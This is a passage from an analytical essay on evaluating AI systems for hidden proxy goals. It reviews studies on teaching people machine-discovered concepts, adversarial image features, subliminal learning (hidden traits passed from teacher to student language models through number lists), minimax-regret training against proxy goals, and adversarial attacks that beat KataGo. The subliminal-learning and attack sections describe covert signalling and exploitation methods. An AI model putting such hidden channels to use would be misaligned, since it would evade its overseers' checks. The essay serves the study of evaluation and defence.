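We also do not know whether everyone learned the same thing. Hegdé asked four trained people to rate how different the two image fragments in each pair looked. For three of them, the ratings matched measured differences between the images better than chance, which suggests that they had noticed similar patterns. An evaluator would want stronger evidence before relying on several people to sort cases by the same unnamed concept.

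### Telling sex from retinal photographs

People in the mammogram study learned something that experts already knew, but researchers have also studied a distinction that only machines had been able to make. Neural networks can tell with considerable accuracy whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, the surface at the back of the eye. Eye doctors cannot. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what a network was using and to teach it to people.

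They first trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They then used it to make maps of the regions that most affected its output, and to alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. The maps mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In the "more male" photographs, thick tubes like blood vessels appeared and the disc became more prominent.

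The researchers used these pictures to come up with hypotheses, not as explanations. They came up with 14, each about something they could measure, such as "the edge of the optic disc is sharper in males". When they tested these on 100 new photographs, nine showed a significant difference. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up. In male eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer in total and had more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

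In each of 100 trials, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical training saw one male eye and one female eye and had to pick the male one. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again without feedback. Both groups began at chance and improved by about 14 percentage points.

Researchers usually report a network's performance as an AUC, the chance that it gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen male eye than to a randomly chosen female eye. That is also the share of pairs the network would get right in the ophthalmologists' test, which makes their scores comparable with the networks' scores. The table adds two larger networks, one from *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) and the other the largest that Delavari and colleagues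 list for comparison, which learned from about 1.8 million images.

| Who or what chose | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% |
| Non-experts before training | 52.0% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% |
| Non-experts after training | 66.2% |
| The network behind the hypotheses, on two sets of images | 66% and 73% |
| Network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* | 93% |
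| Largest network | 97% |

The figures come from different sets of photographs, so small differences between them mean little. But the people clearly caught up with the weaker results of the network that inspired the hypotheses, and remained far behind the larger networks.

Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. Equal scores are weak evidence for that, because two sorters can be right equally often about different cases. Each of the five measurements is also a poor guide on its own. In the set of 400 photographs, the best was the number of junctions between vessels, which differed between the sexes by 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who counted junctions perfectly and used nothing else would get about 58% of pairs right. The participants may have combined several features or picked up something else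 from the 50 practice pairs. Since all the participants had both the presentation and the practice, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the words.

The gap between 66% and 97% has several possible explanations. The researchers could only teach features they had thought to look for. They had no hypothesis about the macula, the central part of the retina, apart from its vessels, although other studies suggest that it differs between the sexes. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes from an outside clinic but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the centre of the macula, so it may well use information from there. A better list of features might have closed part of the gap. A longer course might also have helped, since 15 minutes is very little compared with the thousand or more trials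 in the mammogram study. Part of the larger networks' advantage may also be specific to the photographs they were trained on, since the accuracy of the network described above fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on single images when it was tested on those from the outside clinic.

People may still be able to learn the rest of the signal. In an earlier study that Delavari and colleagues discuss, researchers measured about 40 retinal features that clinicians could already describe. Together, the features that differed between men and women were enough to classify 77.9% of eyes correctly. The researchers did not correct for testing so many features at once, so the true figure may be lower. But the result suggests that much of the difference between male and female eyes is in features people have words for.

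Everything the ophthalmologists learned can also be put into plain English, such as "darker around the optic disc." Nobody had noticed these features because nobody had reason to look for them, but once the researchers found them, explaining them took a few minutes. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage over the non-experts. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill thought to take long experience. When researchers identified the distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices quickly did as well as the professionals.

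This is encouraging for an evaluator, because some machine concepts that seem inexpressible may only be unnoticed. But finding the features took a trained network, 14 guesses, nine of which failed, and 500 further photographs with known answers. The method also doesn't always produce a description. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) later studied patients with diabetic eye disease in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. They found that their networks attended to the macula in women and to the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but they could not identify which features in these regions the networks were responding to.

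### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The ophthalmologists learned from a description as well as from examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used only examples to teach concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Hewitt and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can learn machine concepts.

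AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. To choose a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers took positions in which it clearly preferred one continuation to another and recorded the network's internal activity at each step of both. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) is the activity along the inferior one. Many vectors can satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of its entries zero. Unlike with the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues, the machine's own preferences supplied the examples, and nobody needed to have a concept in mind beforehand.

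Most vectors found in this way are of little use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them for novelty and teachability. To check for novelty, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between strong human players. They kept a vector if patterns typical of AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns typical of human games. To check for teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. A concept passed only if its training positions taught the weaker version more than other positions did.

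Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the selected concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally they tried new positions for the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the final stage than in the first.

Four people are a very small sample, but luck alone does not explain their improvement very well. If a player learned nothing and had a 40% chance of solving each position, with 12 positions in each stage, the player would do better in the final stage about 42% of the time. Four such players would all do better about 3% of the time. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The final positions may have been slightly easier, and the players may also have learned something more general, such as that the answer in this kind of exercise is usually a surprising move. To rule out these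 explanations, the researchers would have needed other grandmasters to study unrelated AlphaZero positions and then take the same final test.

Selecting for teachability also limits the conclusion, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a modest number of examples. This filter would have removed any concepts that cannot be taught this way. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but no evidence about what share they can learn. The result is still not trivial, because people learn very differently from a weaker version of AlphaZero. But an evaluator cannot choose which concept a system's proxy goal depends on, and it may be one that the filter would have removed.

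The participants were also among the best chess players in the world, and an evaluator with ordinary knowledge of a field might not learn the same concepts from the same examples. A grandmaster who has learned a plan from AlphaZero's moves may well be able to explain it afterwards, so these concepts, like the retinal features, may have been unfamiliar rather than impossible to put into words.

### Trained people as sorters of test cases

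In each of these studies, the people who taught the concept already had the right answers. The experimenters had defined the diagonal, medical records gave the diagnosis or the patient's sex, and AlphaZero supplied the moves. An evaluator who wants to teach people a proxy's unnamed concept needs a similar source of right answers, most likely the system's own internal activity. But an evaluator who can use that activity to label teaching examples can also use it to sort the test cases, so training people may be unnecessary.

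One reason is that people can catch mistakes in the labels. The people who checked the medical images for Pahde and colleagues could correct the labels because they knew what a ruler or a pacemaker looked like. Someone who has learned an unnamed concept could perhaps do the same, but only if the lessons were mostly right. People can also judge cases where the evaluator can't see the system's activity, for example because the evaluator works outside the company that built it.

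How useful they are depends on their accuracy, especially if exceptions are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 500 correct answers lacked the feature U. A person who recognised U as reliably as Hegdé's participants had to recognise cancer (75%) would flag 130 answers, of which only 7 or 8 would be exceptions. At the best levels Hegdé reports, a d′ of 2.5 to 3, accuracy would be about 89–93%, and even at 93% only about a fifth of the flagged answers would be exceptions. The ophthalmologists were right 66% of the time, but they could compare two eyes. Judging one eye at a time, they would be right about 61% of the time under the usual statistical assumptions.

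Even sorters this weak could help if half the cases were exceptions, because a model that followed U would be right about only 39% of the correct answers they flagged.

The laboratory categories also suggest why adding more sorters might not help. In Ashby's example, everyone who settled on the best one-dimensional rule would be right 82% of the time and wrong about exactly the same cases, so a majority vote among a hundred of them would still be right 82% of the time. They would agree with each other perfectly, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence that they had learned the concept.

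People who learn from feedback can thus learn a proxy for the concept, just as an AI system can for a goal, so their final test should include many cases where the simple rules give the wrong answer. Such cases are easy to make for stripes or dots, but for a machine's unnamed concept, the teacher would have to guess which simpler rules people are likely to adopt. People could at least put those rules into words.

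Sorting cases is also easier than making them. The laboratory participants only had to choose between two categories, and the ophthalmologists between two pictures. The grandmasters had to find a move without a list of options. That is closer to what a test builder does when inventing a new case, but they were still responding to positions selected using AlphaZero's analysis. None of these experiments required people to construct a new example of what they had learned, such as a chess position in which the concept applies but the move it suggests is a mistake.

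## Whether some machine features stay out of reach of trained people

In the experiments on mammograms, retinal photographs and chess, trained people learned at least part of what they were taught, but people might never learn some harder features, however much they train. The most likely examples are image patterns that look like noise, traces of a hidden trait in lists of numbers, and rules that depend on many variables at once.

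There are three grades of evidence that people cannot learn a feature. The weakest is that people fail at first sight, when nobody has tried to teach them. Stronger evidence is that people still cannot sort new cases after lessons with a certain amount of time and certain aids. The strongest is a demonstration that no lesson could work, for instance because the information cannot reach a person in any form. Often the only evidence for calling a feature "incomprehensible to humans" is that it baffled people who had no training, although the phrase suggests that no lesson could work.

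### Image features that look like noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the slight alterations that make a model misread an adversarial example often act on features that do predict the right label in ordinary pictures. They call such features non-robust. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) is the value of a feature in picture x, scaled to average zero. A useful but non-robust feature satisfies

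E[y · f(x)] > 0 and E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] < 0,

where E is the average over pictures and δ is any permitted small change. The feature predicts the label in untouched pictures, but an opponent who can change each picture slightly can make it point the wrong way.

To show that networks learn these features, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes. They changed each picture slightly until a trained network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though people would still see a dog. They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, a new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave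 all pictures of a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible object would have done worse than guessing, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

The pictures therefore contain predictive patterns that people overlook. Ilyas and colleagues describe these features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but brittle only means that small changes to a picture can disrupt the feature. People might still be able to learn to recognise brittle features, and this experiment did not try to teach anyone to do so.

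Later papers differ on how strange the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as always noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with visible patterns, which may make them easier to interpret than they look, while others are artifacts of a particular dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes some adversarial pictures to blind spots in one network's weights rather than to any predictive feature. If so, those pictures contain no concept for people to learn.

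Researchers have at least tested whether untrained people can guess how a machine labels such pictures. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that networks had labelled wrongly or bizarrely, such as a golden blob labelled a bagel. People usually preferred the machine's label to a random one, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to machine errors. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as average agreement with the machine and ran five experiments of their own. The table gives five of the recalculated results, followed by one from the new experiments.

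| Task | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Choose between the machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Choose among 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures of coloured static | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess how a machine misread a handwritten digit | 16% | 11% |
| Choose among four labels that all suit the picture's obvious features | 28.5% | 25% |

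Much of the agreement between people and networks seems to come from obvious cues. One picture showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano. That is a sensible guess when the alternatives are random, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" fit the curve about as well. For the ten pictures in this experiment, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and fell to 28.5% when the alternatives also suited the picture. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new pictures of static that networks classified with high confidence, and people matched them to labels no better than chance.

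None of these people were trained. In Zhou and Firestone's test with static, people improved from the early trials to the later ones, and the researchers suggested that training might help further. But the same eight pictures stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so people may have improved partly by ruling out pictures they had already chosen for other labels. A proper test would need long training followed by new pictures, as in the mammogram study.

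Eyesight is a separate obstacle. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their vision is less acute or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. In a well-known example, a tiny alteration makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone note that such alterations are often too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it. In that case, no amount of training would let a person see the alteration on that monitor. But software could magnify the difference between the original and altered pictures, and the definition used here permits that aid.

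Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main explanation. The same algorithm produced some pictures that people could interpret and some that they could not, and some attacks succeed by changing an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. If people can see a feature but ignore it, training seems more promising. Non-robust image features therefore belong in the lowest grade, "never taught", except for alterations that the display removes.

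### Number lists that carry a hidden trait

The case for an unlearnable feature is stronger in subliminal learning, where even machines have trouble finding the pattern. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that is not a plain list of numbers and train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Then they ask the student about its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, uses 50 such questions. The student often names the teacher's favourite, although the answers it was trained on contained only numbers.

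The effect can be very large. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), each student learned from 10,000 lists written by its teacher. A student built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers when its teacher had been told to love him, compared with about 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction. But the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and almost absent in Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the animal their teacher had been told to love.

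Several attempts to detect the trait in the numbers have failed. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues could not reveal it by having other language models judge the data, or by showing a model the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

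These failures do not show that the lists lack a readable sign. If the classifier's tiny advantage is real and its errors on different lists are independent, averaging its scores over about 290 lists would raise the AUC to 0.9. And a better reader exists, namely the model that wrote the lists. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use it to recover the teacher's instruction. If the teacher wrote its lists under an instruction s*, then the average loss of the same model under another instruction s, which measures how badly it predicts the lists, is

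L(s) = H + D(s*, s).

H does not depend on s, and D measures how much the model's predictions under s differ from those under s*. Since D is never negative and is zero when s = s*, no other instruction predicts the lists better than s*. In practice, the researchers first adjust vectors that stand in for an instruction until the model predicts the lists well. Then they ask the model to put those vectors into words, and build the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the lists best.

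This method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For data from a cat-loving teacher, it produced an instruction that mentioned "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, named the animal in none of 20 runs when it proposed instructions after seeing examples of the lists and the scores of earlier attempts.

A single list may contain a fair amount of evidence. The model's loss on new lists was 0.410 under the true instruction and 0.516 under its default one. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, a list of 40 tokens would typically be about 70 times as probable under the true instruction. Some of that difference may come from having any unusual instruction, rather than from the love of a particular animal. But only someone who can calculate the model's probabilities can use this evidence, and relying on that calculation does not count as learning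 the pattern.

There is some reason to think people would find the pattern exceptionally hard to learn. Hadley and Gultepe found evidence that the connection between the numbers and the model's preferences is mostly accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as teacher and student. The noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. Instead, the change in the student's preferences became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. People could learn a meaningful sign like the nines, but they might have to memorise thousands of arbitrary connections, and would probably have to start again for each new model.

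This would also explain why the teacher and student usually need the same initial weights. A student that starts with the same accidental connections as the teacher can pick up the trait from the numbers, while an unrelated model has different connections and learns only to produce similar numbers. However, Hu and colleagues cite a study in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. The results with Ministral also show that sharing initial weights does not guarantee that a trait will pass.

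Here too, none of the studies tried to teach people to recognise the lists. The failed classifier shows only that one simple machine learner did not find the pattern. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probability a model gave each token with and without an instruction to love owls. On average, five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference. A teacher could highlight those five and see whether people learned anything from them. If people still failed after thousands of examples, the evidence would move up a grade, but it would not prove that they cannot learn the pattern.

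Everyone has the concept of loving owls, so people easily understand the student model's resulting preference, even though they cannot recognize the sign of it in the data.

### Rules that combine many variables

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can handle at once, a limit that could make some rules hard to learn even when every part is familiar. They asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as when fertiliser helps plants in wet soil but not in dry soil. In a three-way interaction, how much soil moisture changes the fertiliser's effect depends on a third variable, such as temperature. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and their accuracy on a five-way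 interaction was no better than chance. The researchers concluded that people can handle about four variables at once.

Participants' confidence fell along with their performance, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where several of the researchers worked. A blog post, *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), describes the participants as academics used to interpreting this kind of data. If that is right, professional experience did not remove the limit. The result fits a broader finding in *The Magical Mystery Four* that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in their central memory store.

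Of the three candidates, this one comes closest to a case where people were taught a concept and still failed to learn it. But the participants had experience with such graphs in general, and there is no sign that they were taught five-way interactions and then tested again. They had the graphs to help them, so a chart alone was evidently not enough to overcome the difficulty.

Notes should change much more. Suppose each variable has two values, and a, b, c and d are the average results for the four combinations of two variables. The two-way interaction is

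(a − b) − (c − d).

A three-way interaction is the difference between two such results, and so on. A five-way interaction involves 32 averages, which a person with a notepad can reduce to one number by 31 subtractions, holding only two numbers in mind at a time. A spreadsheet can do this at once. Halford and colleagues chose problems that people could not easily break into parts in their heads, but the arithmetic can be broken into parts on paper. The person can then sort cases correctly, even though they may have no intuitive sense of the result.

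A concept can involve five interacting variables and still be learnable. Suppose a system rejects a report if it has an odd number of five possible faults. If each fault is equally likely to be present or absent, knowing about any four of them doesn't help you predict the decision, so this is a pure five-way interaction. Yet a child could apply the rule by counting the faults. The difficulty depends on whether people know a procedure that lets them deal with one variable at a time.

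Familiar structure also helps, because people commonly group several steps into one. In Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the example is a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" instead of tracking each egg. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) explains that once people have a mental pattern in long-term memory, it takes up only one place in working memory. In one of the paper's experiments, 220 students worked out the order of three or four letters from statements such as "B is less than G". They had no time limit but could not write drafts, and they averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Ordering letters is easier than interpreting an interaction, because people can build the order step by step. In a later experiment, a warm-up task with analogies such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to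 food" helped students learn what a statistical interaction is, but that falls well short of training people to handle five variables.

People who lack a procedure or notes may fail without noticing. According to the University of Queensland's release, an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision. An evaluator who did this would sort cases by the wrong concept, like the students who kept using a one-dimensional rule for a diagonal boundary.

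### Testing behaviour without learning the feature

The image features are the easiest of these to test for. Each altered picture that Ilyas and colleagues made is a separating input, because the visible animal indicates one label and the non-robust features indicate another. If a picture plainly shows a dog and the network answers "cat", an evaluator can mark the answer wrong without seeing what caused it. But a network that passes on pictures altered in one way may fail on pictures altered in another.

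A program can generate the test cases for a rule that combines variables. Suppose a bank wants a system to approve borrowers who will repay, but the system follows a complicated rule about five yes-or-no facts. There are only 32 combinations of those facts, so an evaluator could find past borrowers of every type and compare the system's decisions with what happened to the loans. The evaluator doesn't need to understand the rule but does need to know which five facts matter. If the evaluator had to consider 30 facts, there would be over a billion combinations.

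Evaluators could also test for a proxy goal that depends on the hidden pattern in number lists. Suppose developers want a system to reward lists that follow the instructions, but it gives higher scores to lists from an owl-loving model. An evaluator could generate 100 correct lists from a model instructed to love owls and 100 from the same model without that instruction, record which is which, and compare the scores. Nobody would have to recognise the pattern, because the evaluator would already know how each list was made. However, the evaluator would need some reason to suspect that a model's love of owls affects the scores its lists receive.

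In subliminal learning itself, the trait is one of the student's preferences, so an evaluator can ask about it, but the answer may depend on the exact circumstances of the test. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students from a wolf-loving teacher. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test left it out, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A test without the opening instruction would have missed most of the effect. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones (LoRA), so it may be less dangerous with some training methods than with others.

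The evaluator also has to ask about the right trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, while students of teachers that hated it did so in 3%. Yet the second group still gave the word a higher probability than the original model did and represented unrelated images as closer to crimson, changes that a question about favourite colours would barely have revealed.

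## Whether separating inputs can be found without knowing the proxy

The test with number lists helps only an evaluator who already suspects that a love of owls affects the scores. An evaluator without that suspicion can still vary the inputs widely and check whether the system behaves as intended on each. A small counting example shows when this is enough.

### Counting rules over five features

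The bank's system in the earlier example judges borrowers by five yes-or-no facts, which could all have ordinary names, such as "has a job" or "has missed a payment". A rule assigns "approve" or "reject" to each of the 32 combinations of facts, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Someone reading one rule per second, day and night, would need 136 years to read them all.

Training rules out most of them. If the training data cover 24 of the 32 combinations and the system decides all of those correctly, 2^8 = 256 rules still fit, one for each way of deciding the other eight. One of these is the intended rule and the other 255 are possible proxies. Each proxy differs from the intended rule on at least one of the eight missing combinations, so an evaluator who tries all eight, and knows the right decision for each, will catch any of the 255 without having to list them.

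Each combination missing from training adds one test but doubles the number of rules that fit, so the advantage of testing over listing grows as more combinations are missing. If training covered only 12 combinations, over a million rules would fit, but 20 tests would still settle which one the system follows.

### A feature that nobody varied

Suppose the system can also see whether an application came on a short or a long form. The bank gives the long form to anyone who has missed a payment, so the other facts determine the form's length, and nobody considers that the system might use it.

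Six features give 64 combinations and 2^64 possible rules, but only 32 of the combinations can occur while the bank keeps matching the form to the payment record. After training and all eight tests, the evaluator has seen the system decide all 32 correctly. The other 32 combinations remain untested, so 2^32 rules, again about 4.3 billion, still fit. If the bank later gives everyone the short form, a system that relied on the form may start lending to people it should reject.

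To reveal the problem, the tests need applications in which the form varies independently of the other facts, and this can happen without anyone noticing. More tests of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better vocabulary, since "long form" is plain English, just as the position of the coin in CoinRun was easy to name. Suppose the evaluator borrows applications from another bank, which hands out the two forms at random in equal numbers. A system that decided by the form alone would get about half of these applications wrong, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. The evaluator might never find out what the system was using, but would know that it did not follow the intended rule.

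Random variation is less likely to expose a proxy that rarely departs from the intended goal. If a share s of the possible test inputs are separating inputs, the chance that n random tests include none of them is (1 − s)^n. A proxy that differs from the intended rule on one of 64 equally common combinations would pass all 100 random tests about 21% of the time. Likewise, the unnamed feature U was hard to test for with the original training answers because it almost always occurred with correctness.

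There are therefore too many possible rules to list every proxy, even if every feature has a name. Tests fail because some feature stays correlated with the others in both training and testing, not because the list is incomplete. Naming that feature helps if it prompts someone to vary it.

The example treats all fitting rules alike, but real learners favour some over others. Only ten of the 4.3 billion rules follow a single fact or its opposite, and a network may well be more likely to learn one of those than a rule with 32 arbitrary entries. An evaluator who knew which rules a system tends to learn could write a short list with a good chance of including the actual proxy. These tendencies are hard to discover, as the maze experiments showed when one system favoured shape and another favoured colour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also set them aside, so their result about ordinary training shows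 when a system could learn a proxy, but not how likely it is to do so.

Real features, such as a borrower's income or the tone of a letter, also come in degrees, so no set of tests covers every combination of values. Passing the tests is reassuring about untested cases only if the system treats similar inputs similarly, and adversarial examples show that it may not. A language model may also respond differently to the same input on another occasion, which cannot happen in the example.

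### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

When separating inputs are rare, most random tests miss them. A search can do better by concentrating on inputs where the system falls short of the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build such a search into training.

They study what they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. Distinguishing levels are those that separate the proxy from the true goal, and in this kind of shift they are rarer in training than in deployment. The main worry is an extreme shift, where distinguishing levels are very rare in training but make up nearly all of the levels in deployment.

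Ordinary training maximises the average return, so rare levels count for little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret instead, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here V(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ under the true goal. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The method is called minimax regret because its aim is to minimize the worst-case regret.

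Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. Its regret is zero on levels with the cheese in that corner, but high on levels with the cheese elsewhere, because it misses cheese that a better policy would get. The adversary therefore picks levels with the cheese elsewhere, although it has no concept of a corner and nobody has told it which proxy to look for.

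Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible on every level and so has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level. Its average return in deployment is therefore at most ε below the best possible, whatever the mixture of these levels. This guarantee does not depend on the proxy, so it holds for every proxy. The bound is looser if the agent can see only part of the level.

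Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. In the bank example, an adversary that could change the borrower but not the form would never expose a system that relied on the form. The second assumption is also demanding, because developers may not have thought about what they want in unusual situations.

In practice, nobody can compute worst-case regret exactly, so the researchers compared several approximations in three small maze games. In one game the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and earned its reward by opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good policy. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time. The share of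 distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

With ordinary training, the agent followed the proxy in the corner and chest games unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest method replayed difficult levels, made altered copies of them, and used the exact best return for each level. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

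A weaker adversary that could only replay levels from training failed when distinguishing levels were too rare there. When training contained none, altering levels helped only if the alterations could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

In the chest game, the adversary that altered levels did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return. It used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level as its estimate. With only three chests, the agent seldom got a high return by luck, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return and therefore the regret. The strongest method avoided this by using an algorithm the researchers had written to solve each level, but few real tasks have such an algorithm.

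### The attack on superhuman Go programs

Every game of Go has an undisputed result, so Go is a good place to search for failures without a hypothesis. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first weaker versions and then stronger ones. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. The researchers trained it to win without specifying a weakness to look for.

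The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

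KataGo lost most games to the attacker even when it looked far ahead. When it examined 4,096 positions before each move, far more than it needs to outplay the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker, and training it took only about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

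Guesswork did much worse than this search. The researchers also wrote simple strategies inspired by their attackers' play, such as placing stones around the edge of the board, but none worked well against the protected KataGo, even when KataGo played without search.

People could learn the strategy once the program had found it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, studied the attacker's games and used the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo that people outside the research team ran. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

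Here the search found the separating inputs before anyone described the weakness, and it needed only the result of each game. But people find rings of stones easy to recognise, so the case does not show that they could describe every weakness a search finds.

KataGo's weakness also looks more like a gap in ability than a proxy goal, because the program seems to misjudge rings. A similar search should work for a proxy goal if the score reflects the intended goal, but few tasks have a score as reliable as the result of a Go game.

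Later defences show that passing the tests a search has already found is weak evidence that a system will pass new ones. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

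In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they alternated nine rounds of defence and attack. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how a newly trained attacker did against each program.

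| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence and attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

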